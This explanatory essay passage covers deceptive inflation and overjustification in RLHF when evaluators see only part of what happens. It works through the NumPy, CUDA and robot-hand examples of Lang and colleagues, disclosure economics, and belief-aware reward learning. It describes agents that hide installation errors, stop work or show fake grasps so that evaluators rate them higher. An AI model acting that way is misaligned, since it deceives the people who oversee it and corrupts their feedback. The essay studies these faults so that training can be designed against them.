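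Another difference, which Emmons pointed out to Filan, is that in RLHF the person who receives the signal bears the loss. Filan wasn't immediately sure, and Emmons conceded that one could also say the agent loses out, in the sense that it fails at what its designers wanted. But the agent does no worse by its own objective, so someone else bears the loss.

In the NumPy example, the agent does lose some reward through verbose logging, because the evaluator dislikes the report and lowers the rating for it. The logging lowers the rating by 0.5 on average but removes an underestimate of 2.25, for a net gain of 1.75. An able worker who pays 0.5 for a wage increase of 1 makes the same kind of calculation, but with verbose logging the user loses the 0.5 as well. The agent avoids such a loss only if the evaluator doesn't notice what caused it, for example if a robot risks breaking a porcelain plate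 in a room without a camera.

### Silence as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) considers a seller who can't lie but may stay silent. The seller has boxes that each hold between 0 and 100 apples, and can choose whether to label them. A buyer who sees no label can conclude the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". Likewise, "at least six" must mean exactly six. Since buyers assume the worst that fits the label, the seller does best by stating the exact number.

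Economists call this unravelling. The seller with the best goods discloses their quality so as not to look average, which gives the second-best seller the same reason to disclose, and so on down to the worst. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, working paper 1979, journal version 1981) has a similar result, in which buyers assume that anything a salesman withholds is unfavourable.

Unravelling does no harm if disclosure is free. If the NumPy report cost nothing, an evaluator with 0% trust would get an agent with a true return of 3, the same as with default logging. Grossman assumes that disclosure costs almost nothing, but gives an example where it wouldn't. A doctor who wanted to explain a contribution to the study of ulcers might have to give the patient four years of medical training. An AI system has a similar problem when it has to prove its work to someone without the necessary expertise.

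*Truthful Disclosure of Information* (Jovanovic, 1982) finds that when disclosure is costly, sellers disclose more than is best for society. The best policy in that model is to subsidise sales without disclosure, although Jovanovic cautions that the results seem to depend on special features of the model.

Rewarding silence would backfire in the NumPy example. If the sceptic, now with 0% trust, adds 2 points to every silent log, the apparent return is 3 for stopping, 2.5 for verbose logging and 1.5 for default logging, so the agent would stop. Unlike sellers in a pure disclosure model, who have goods of a given quality and decide only what to reveal, the agent also decides whether to do the work.

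*Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2017) studies someone, such as a manager, who chooses a project and then decides whether to reveal how it is going. The manager cares about the project's outcome and about what an observer believes it will be. The observer never sees which project the manager chose.

In their opening example, the manager cares only about what the observer believes the outcome to be. The safe project always yields 4. The risky one yields 0 or 6 with equal probability, which averages 3. Half the time, the manager gets evidence of the outcome and can show it or withhold it. If the observer expects the safe project, they take silence to mean 4. A manager who secretly switches to the risky project can then show a 6 and hide a 0, which raises the average belief to 4.5. The observer anticipates this, so the safe project can't last, and the manager ends up with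 the risky project and an average belief of 3. Default logging fails in the same way, because the observer's belief is correct for the expected choice but doesn't change when the actual choice does.

Their variant with projects of differing transparency comes closest to overjustification. Suppose a hidden project always yields 10 but never produces evidence. A visible project yields 12 or 0 with equal probability, averaging 6, and always produces evidence. The manager gives equal weight to the true outcome and the observer's belief, and the observer, who expects the visible project, takes a lack of evidence to mean 0. The hidden project is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 to the manager and the visible one 6, so the manager chooses the visible project, which yields less on average, because its results can be shown.

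Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that in this variant the manager's payoff is at least the best possible payoff multiplied by the weight on the true outcome. With equal weights, the manager loses at most half of the best possible payoff. An agent trained only on apparent return gives no weight to the true outcome, so the guaranteed payoff is zero.

They also find that the manager chooses the best project if the observer sees the outcome with a fixed probability for each project and the manager can't withhold anything. A rival who benefits from bad news can have a similar effect. In the opening example, suppose a rival is as likely as the manager to get evidence and reveals it when the outcome is 0. Switching to the risky project then lowers the average belief from 4 to 3.5, so the manager stays with the safe one. But if the rival is better informed than the manager, the manager becomes too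 cautious.

Disclosure can distort decisions even when disclosing is free. Edmans, Heinle and Huang (2013) show that committing to disclose a lot can lead a company's manager to sacrifice what can't be disclosed to improve what can, for instance by cutting investment. A coding agent has a similar incentive to neglect security when its evaluation measures only speed.

### How suspicious people are

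These models assume that people draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested this with 324 participants in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News*. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more for higher guesses, and receivers for more accurate ones. In theory, every sender with a number above 1 should reveal it, and receivers should take silence to mean 1.

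About 95% of senders with a 4 or 5 revealed their number, but most of those with a 2 kept quiet. Keeping quiet was the profitable choice because receivers guessed too high when they saw no number. They correctly thought that senders almost never revealed a 1, but underestimated how often senders revealed a 2 or 3.

Over 45 rounds, participants who never learned the hidden numbers did not reach the predicted behaviour, even if they switched between the two roles. Those who switched roles and learned the true number after every round eventually reached it. Telling participants late in the session how often senders revealed each number was not enough to produce it.

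If evaluators of AI systems behave like the people in the experiment, they will start out too trusting, and training will favour concealment over proof that takes extra effort. This would fit the evidence from language models, where deceptive inflation is much easier to find than overjustification. Evaluators who regularly learn what really happened should become more suspicious, which should make overjustification more common. These are predictions about RLHF rather than findings, because the experiment involved people playing a simple game.

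### Whether overjustification is bad

Filan accepted that overjustification is bad by definition, but said that "from a broader perspective" he rather liked the idea of a robot putting effort into keeping him informed. That information is useful to someone who worries about an AI system's mistakes or has to design the next system.

Emmons wasn't sure that overjustification was worth worrying about in itself. He saw it as a trade-off between two things people want, a good outcome and knowing about it, and not necessarily as a new danger. He described it to Filan as a hopeful force, because the same training that rewards deception also rewards informing people about what the agent does well.

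That last restriction matters because Filan's designer would most want to know about failures. Like the child who has no reason to lift the couch, the agent has no incentive to reveal them unless silence looks even worse.

One way to take the value of information seriously is to include it in the true objective. Let v be the value to the sceptic of knowing whether NumPy is installed. Verbose logging always tells them, through either a report or an error message. Default logging tells them only when the installation fails, which is half the time. Stopping leaves them in doubt. The true returns become:

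| Policy after Python | Without v | v = 0.5 | v = 1 | v = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default logging | 3 | 3.25 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Verbose logging | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Stop | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Above v = 1, verbose logging is the best policy. The sceptic can tell whether they know, so their ratings rise by the same amounts as the true returns, and the errors stay the same. Underestimation is still 2.25 lower with verbose logging than with default logging, but true return is no longer lower, so the same behaviour by the agent now counts as justification rather than overjustification.

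Anyone can remove the label by choosing a large enough v, so the value needs independent support. Knowing is worth no more than the cost of finding out another way. If the user can check for NumPy with a single command at a cost of 0.2, knowing is worth at most 0.2 to them. The extra knowledge from verbose logging is then worth at most 0.1, which doesn't justify a cost of 0.5. Adding v may also count the same benefit twice. Lang and colleagues say the evaluator would rather not see the report, so the penalty of 1 presumably already allows for whatever the report is worth to the evaluator.

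The value of proof also depends on the sceptic's doubt about the agent. If the sceptic could rely on the agent to use default logging, they could infer from a silent log that NumPy was installed. Both kinds of logging would then provide full knowledge, and default logging would be better by 0.5 whatever the value of v. The sceptic may be right to accept that loss to get proof from an agent they can't trust, but they would be better off with an agent they could trust.

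Valuing information also doesn't ensure that training provides it. With v = 2 and the trusting evaluator, verbose logging has the highest true return, 4.5, and the evaluator rates it correctly. But they rate stopping higher, at 5.5, because they are fairly sure that NumPy is there. If the information is mainly useful to the developers, the evaluator may not count it at all. Developers who want it would have to reward it deliberately, as OpenAI did when it accepted lower accuracy in exchange for solutions that people could check.

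## Reward learning that allows for what the evaluator could see

In the NumPy example, the best policy is default logging. Naive RLHF learns a different policy from the evaluator's choices, but a learner that accounts for the evaluator's beliefs can usually find default logging from those same choices.

Emmons gave Filan an extreme example of how this works. An evaluator mistakes blue for red and red for blue, perhaps because of a wrong setting on their screen. Suppose they choose blue objects over red ones 88% of the time. Naive RLHF infers that blue is worth 2 more units of reward than red. A learner with a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs infers that red is worth 2 more than blue.

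Lang and colleagues build this correction into the training of the reward model. Ordinary training puts the model's scores for two trajectories directly into the Boltzmann rule. Their version first averages the scores over the trajectories that the evaluator thinks could have produced each observation, weighted by the belief B, and then puts these averages into the rule. The developers have to supply B and the inverse temperature β.

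### What the choices leave open

The robot hand's evaluator, who thinks an apparent grasp is 75% likely to be real, rates it 3 points above a visible miss. If we fix the value of a miss at 0, a learner that has B can conclude that

0.75 × G(grasp) + 0.25 × G(hover) = 3

The true returns, 4 for grasping and 0 for hovering, satisfy this equation. So do 3 and 3, which naive RLHF learns, and 2 and 6, which would make hovering the best behaviour. More comparisons from the same evaluator would only confirm the equation.

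The ambiguity is the set of differences between return functions that this evaluator's feedback could never reveal. For the robot hand, it consists of every change that shifts the value of hovering three times as much as the value of grasping, in the opposite direction.

Theorem 5.2 by Lang and colleagues describes the ambiguity in general. A return function G̃ fits all of the evaluator's choices exactly when

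G̃ = G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ meets two conditions. For every observation, the average of G′ over the trajectories the evaluator believes possible is zero. And G′, like the true return, is a sum of rewards for single states.

B is a matrix with a row for each observation and a column for each trajectory. Multiplying it by a return function gives the apparent return of each observation. The kernel of B, ker B, contains the return functions that B maps to zero. A second matrix, Γ, converts rewards for states into returns for trajectories, and its image, im Γ, contains every return function it can produce. The ambiguity is the intersection ker B ∩ im Γ. If this contains only zero, the choices determine the true return up to a constant.

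The proof inverts the Boltzmann rule. Two return functions lead to the same choices only if they give the same differences in apparent return, so B must turn G̃ − G into some constant c. B averages using the evaluator's probabilities, which add up to 1, so it leaves c unchanged and turns G̃ − G − c into zero. If the evaluator sees everything, B leaves return functions unchanged, so there is no ambiguity, which is the benchmark result by Skalse and colleagues.

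Unlike the harmless ambiguity about single states that remains even with perfect feedback, this one can change which policy is best.

### Why rewards for states help

A learner that knows the evaluator's beliefs still can't rule out the apparent return, which is the return function that naive RLHF learns, unless it also assumes that returns are sums of rewards for states. Suppose the evaluator considers only trajectories that could have produced what they saw. The apparent return gives all of these trajectories the same value, so averaging over them leaves that value unchanged, and the apparent return always fits the evaluator's choices.

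With this assumption, a learner can distinguish doing good work from displaying it, as Emmons suggested to Filan. In the example of the child with the broom, suppose the parents value a clean room at 3 and subtract 1 for each trip the child makes past the television. If they don't see the broom, they think the room is 20% likely to be clean, but one trip convinces them it is clean. They therefore rate no trips at 0.6, one trip at 2 and two trips at 1, so naive RLHF would favour one trip.

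The second trip adds no evidence and lowers the rating by 1, so each trip must itself take 1 point off. The first trip still raises the rating by 1.4, so the rise in the parents' belief from 20% to 100% must add 2.4 points. A clean room is therefore worth 2.4 / 0.8 = 3 points, and the child should clean it without walking past the television.

The same kind of reasoning solves the NumPy example. Both evaluators rate an empty log at 0 and a log with only an error at −1, so a failure costs 1. They rate Python followed by an error at 0, so Python without the error must be worth 1. The learner now has the value of stopping after Python, although no log ever proves that the agent stopped. The sceptic, with a trust of 10%, rates a silent log at 1.5, which gives

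0.1 × G(NumPy installed) + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5, so G(NumPy installed) = 6

The learner also gets a true return of 6 from the trusting evaluator's rating of 5.5, even though the two evaluators disagree by 4 points about a silent log. Default logging comes out as the best policy.

The ambiguity disappears here because a failure must carry the same penalty with and without Python. Without this constraint, a learner could raise the value of NumPy and lower the value of stopping while keeping their average at 1.5. The belief-aware learner can separate the two values because of the mismatch between the two penalties, which the naive reward model could not fit.

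The calculation fails if the evaluator's trust is exactly zero, because their choices then contain no information about the value of a silent installation. An evaluator who has checked several computers and found NumPy on none of them could have zero trust.

### Why the CUDA example stays ambiguous

A successful CUDA installation leaves the same message whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Lang and colleagues point out that the evaluator's choices therefore reveal only an average of the values of these two cases. Suppose the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely when they see a success message, and rates the message at 11. Success is truly worth 11 in both cases, but the evaluator's choices would fit equally well with values of 21 when errors are suppressed and 1 when they are left visible. If the installation succeeds half the time, the second pair of values gives hiding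 errors an average return of 8 and installing openly −1.5, so the agent would hide its errors.

Another reason, which Emmons gave Filan, is that stopping and hiding a failure look the same. This alone doesn't have to cause ambiguity, since stopping and a silent success look the same in the NumPy example without causing any. Here it causes ambiguity because the evaluator is equally suspicious of an empty log and of one that mentions only the drivers.

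Suppose the evaluator instead saw a 20% chance of a hidden failure behind an empty log and a 50% chance behind one with only the drivers. They would rate the two logs at −1.2 and −2. The logs with visible errors show that the drivers are worth 1, yet the second log is rated 0.8 lower, so the extra 30 percentage points of suspicion must lower its rating by 1.8. A hidden failure is therefore worth −6, which is the true value. When the evaluator is equally suspicious of both logs, the ratings differ only by the value of the drivers, and the learner can't work out how bad a hidden failure is.

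In general, the evaluator has to assign different probabilities to the possible outcomes on different occasions. Noise can provide this variation, but a blind spot does not. In one example by Lang and colleagues, two actions have returns of −1 and 2, and the evaluator sees the right one two times out of three. They rate what they see at 0 in one case and 1 in the other. The learner can correct for the noise and recover the true difference of 3, even without a record of what the evaluator saw.

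### The simulation with a belief-aware learner

Lang and colleagues repeated their four simulated cases with a learner that had the synthetic evaluator's exact beliefs:

| Example and chance of success | Evaluator's belief about a log with no second message | Naive learner (true loss) | Belief-aware learner (true loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% likely to hide a failure | Hide errors (0.5) | Hide errors (0.5) |
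| CUDA, 10% | 90% likely to hide a failure | Install openly (3.5) | Stop (0) |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% likely to mean success | Stop (2) | Default logging (0) |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% likely to mean success | Verbose logging (0.5) | Default logging (0) |

The belief-aware learner found the best policy in three of four cases, and in the NumPy example it removed both deceptive inflation and overjustification. Lang and colleagues attribute its success in the CUDA case with poor odds to luck, because their theory predicts that the ratings still leave the reward ambiguous there. For example, every rating would stay the same if stopping were worth −2.6 instead of 1 and a hidden failure −4.6 instead of −5, with matching changes to the runs without drivers. But installing openly, at −2.5, would then seem better than stopping.

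The evaluators are no better informed than before. The sceptic still underrates default logging and would rate verbose logging higher. A developer who judged the repair by evaluators' ratings would probably reject it.

### Errors in the assumed belief

Developers can at best estimate what an evaluator believes. Theorem 5.4 by Lang and colleagues limits the damage when there is no ambiguity. Let ρ be an upper limit on the size of the error in the assumed belief matrix. If ρ is small enough, the learned return function G̃ satisfies

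‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ × ‖G‖ × (12X²Y³ + XY)

The double bars denote the length of a vector of returns. Y is the largest factor by which B can stretch a return function that comes from rewards for states. X is 1 divided by the square of the smallest such factor, so it is large when B nearly erases some difference between return functions. The same limit applies to the error in any policy's average return, so the learned policy can be worse than the best one by at most twice that limit.

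In the NumPy example, the sceptic's rating of a silent log depends only slightly on the value of NumPy, and the learner has to magnify this effect. If the assumed trust is 11% instead of the true 10%, the learned value of a run with NumPy is about 5.5 instead of 6. At an assumed trust of 20%, the value falls to 3.5 and verbose logging seems best. The switch to verbose logging occurs at 12.5%. For the trusting evaluator, whose true trust is 90%, an assumed trust of 80% gives a value of about 6.6, and any assumed trust above zero still leads to default logging.

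If ambiguity remains, even a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs can lead to a worse result than naive RLHF does. In an example by Lang and colleagues, actions a and b look the same and are equally good, while c looks different and is better. If a and b are worth 2 and c is worth 3, naive RLHF learns all three values correctly and picks c. If the evaluator thinks a and b are equally likely, a belief-aware learner could settle on 6 for a, −2 for b and 3 for c, and pick a.

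Lang and colleagues call for research on how to pick a safe return function from those that fit, or how to act cautiously without knowing which is right. The robot hand example shows that caution can lower the return. A learner that maximises the return it can guarantee under every return function that fits would grasp 75% of the time and hover 25%, in proportion to the evaluator's belief, because the possible errors in the two values cancel only at that ratio. This guarantees a return of 3, compared with 4 for always grasping.

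### Without exact knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs

Nobody could list the probability that an evaluator gives to every possible run of a real coding agent, so Lang and Forré use features instead. Features can also reduce ambiguity by limiting what the evaluator might care about. Suppose only one feature matters for the robot hand, whether it holds the object. The evaluator rates an apparent grasp at 3 and believes it has this feature to a degree of 0.75, so the feature is worth 3 / 0.75 = 4. Hovering lacks the feature and is worth 0. The learner gets the right answer because hovering can no longer have a value of its own, but it would also miss any harm that hovering did.

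A learner can infer the value of a feature even if evaluators sometimes overlook it. Lang and Forré consider people who check programs for security vulnerabilities. Suppose a working program is worth 3 and a vulnerability subtracts 5. An evaluator notices a vulnerability in one program and rates that program −2, but overlooks a vulnerability in another and rates that program 3. From these ratings and the evaluator's beliefs, the learner can infer that a vulnerability subtracts 5 and correct the second program's value to −2. If the evaluator had overlooked both vulnerabilities, even a return function that rewards vulnerabilities would have fitted the feedback.

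Lang and Forré also relax the requirement that the learner know the evaluator's features. Instead, the learner's belief model must cover the evaluator's, meaning that for any values the evaluator attaches to their own features, some set of values in the learner's model gives every trajectory the same true return and every observation the same apparent return. The learner's features can otherwise be quite different from the evaluator's.

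They prove that a covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the evaluator's true model, so a model can be too flexible. If it leaves no ambiguity, any values in it that reproduce the evaluator's feedback also give the true return function. In one example, a hand presses a button on a small grid, and some mirror-image positions look the same to the evaluator. A learner that gives every position its own reward covers the evaluator's model, but it could overvalue one position and undervalue its mirror image without changing any rating. Requiring mirror images to have equal rewards removes the ambiguity, and the model still covers the evaluator's because this evaluator doesn't care about orientation.

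For realistic tasks, Lang and Forré propose to use the internal activations of a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data, as features. Earlier research has found that simple weighted sums of such activations can represent many human concepts. The proposal has three steps:

1. Run a version of the model that understands things as the evaluator does on what the evaluator saw, and record its activations.
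2. Find a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum predicts the evaluator's ratings.
3. Run the full model on the complete trajectory and apply the same weights.

Lang and Forré call the first step the most speculative. If the evaluator only lacks information, the developers can use the same model and give it only the information the evaluator had. This is ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model no longer gets more information than the evaluator while it learns from the ratings. If the evaluator also lacks expertise, Lang and Forré suggest prompting or fine-tuning the model to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. But a model may imitate people's mistakes in its answers while its activations still represent the truth. The second step would then attach the weights to the wrong features.

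The paper is purely theoretical. It assumes that the learner's model covers the evaluator's exactly, and leaves a version of Theorem 5.4 for approximate models to future work. It also assumes that returns are weighted sums of features and that the learned return function can take whole trajectories as input. If evaluators give comparisons instead of ratings, the guarantee generally fails for foundation models, because their total activation strength varies between inputs and so the unknown constant in the ratings no longer affects every trajectory equally.

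### Giving evaluators more information

Modelling an evaluator's beliefs can't recover differences that those beliefs don't reflect. Emmons told Filan that in such cases it is "just pushing the puck one layer back". Developers can instead change what evaluators find out.

Emmons suggests tools that let evaluators investigate what an agent did on a computer or on the internet. These take time to build and use, but they can reduce both overjustification and deceptive inflation. In the NumPy example, a command that checks for the package would lead either evaluator to rate every policy at its true return, so training would favour default logging. If each check counts as a loss of 0.2, the total loss from 1,000 checks during training is 200. The better agent makes up for this after 400 runs with the sceptic, or 100 with the trusting evaluator. However, the tool has to reveal the information the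 evaluator is missing. Recovering suppressed error messages would solve the CUDA example but wouldn't help with NumPy, where errors are already visible.

**A mix of full and partial checks.** Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few laborious evaluations based on full information with many easier ones based on partial information. This can also reduce both faults, but the benefit depends on how the learner uses the checks. Suppose evaluators inspect the computer itself for a random share of runs and rate the rest from the log, and a naive learner averages all the ratings. The learner switches to default logging only when the trusting evaluator inspects more than 58% of runs, or the sceptic more than 78%.

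A belief-aware learner could need far fewer inspections. For the robot hand, comparing some real grasps with hovers through a second camera would show that their values differ by 4. This difference and the equation from the ordinary video together determine both values.

Fully checking a small share of answers can help even without a model of the evaluator's beliefs. Rentschler and Roberts found this when they showed the evaluator the correct answer to 1% of problems. The audits that Wang and colleagues tested address deceptive inflation more directly than overjustification, because they penalized only overrated answers.

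Evaluators could ask the agent what it did. Honest answers would reduce both overjustification and deceptive inflation, since one true sentence could replace the long NumPy report, and an agent that had stopped would have to admit it. Lang and colleagues note that asking may avoid the need to model the evaluator's beliefs, but developers would have to find out what the AI model believes and translate it into human terms. The researchers described this in 2024 as an unsolved problem. If training rewards answers for winning approval, questions may reduce overjustification by making it easier for the agent to prove what it did, but increase deceptive inflation by making false assurances just as easy.

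The agent could also ask the evaluator questions. Emmons and Filan discussed an agent that asks whether someone would rather it tried and failed or didn't try at all. A belief-aware learner could use the answer to resolve part of the ambiguity in the CUDA example, but naive RLHF has no way to apply it elsewhere.

Evaluators can delay their feedback until they know the outcome, which avoids the problem that Liang and colleagues found with early ratings of shopping advice. A user who rates the agent after running a program that needs NumPy knows whether the package is installed. Stopping then no longer looks like success, and the agent doesn't need a long report to show that the installation worked, so both faults disappear. But if only some users ever need NumPy, the rest still have to guess from the log. For a naive learner that averages the ratings, the delay then works like a random inspection,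 and the same thresholds of 58% and 78% apply. Waiting also slows training, and it does little for problems that rarely come to light, such as a security vulnerability that nobody has exploited.
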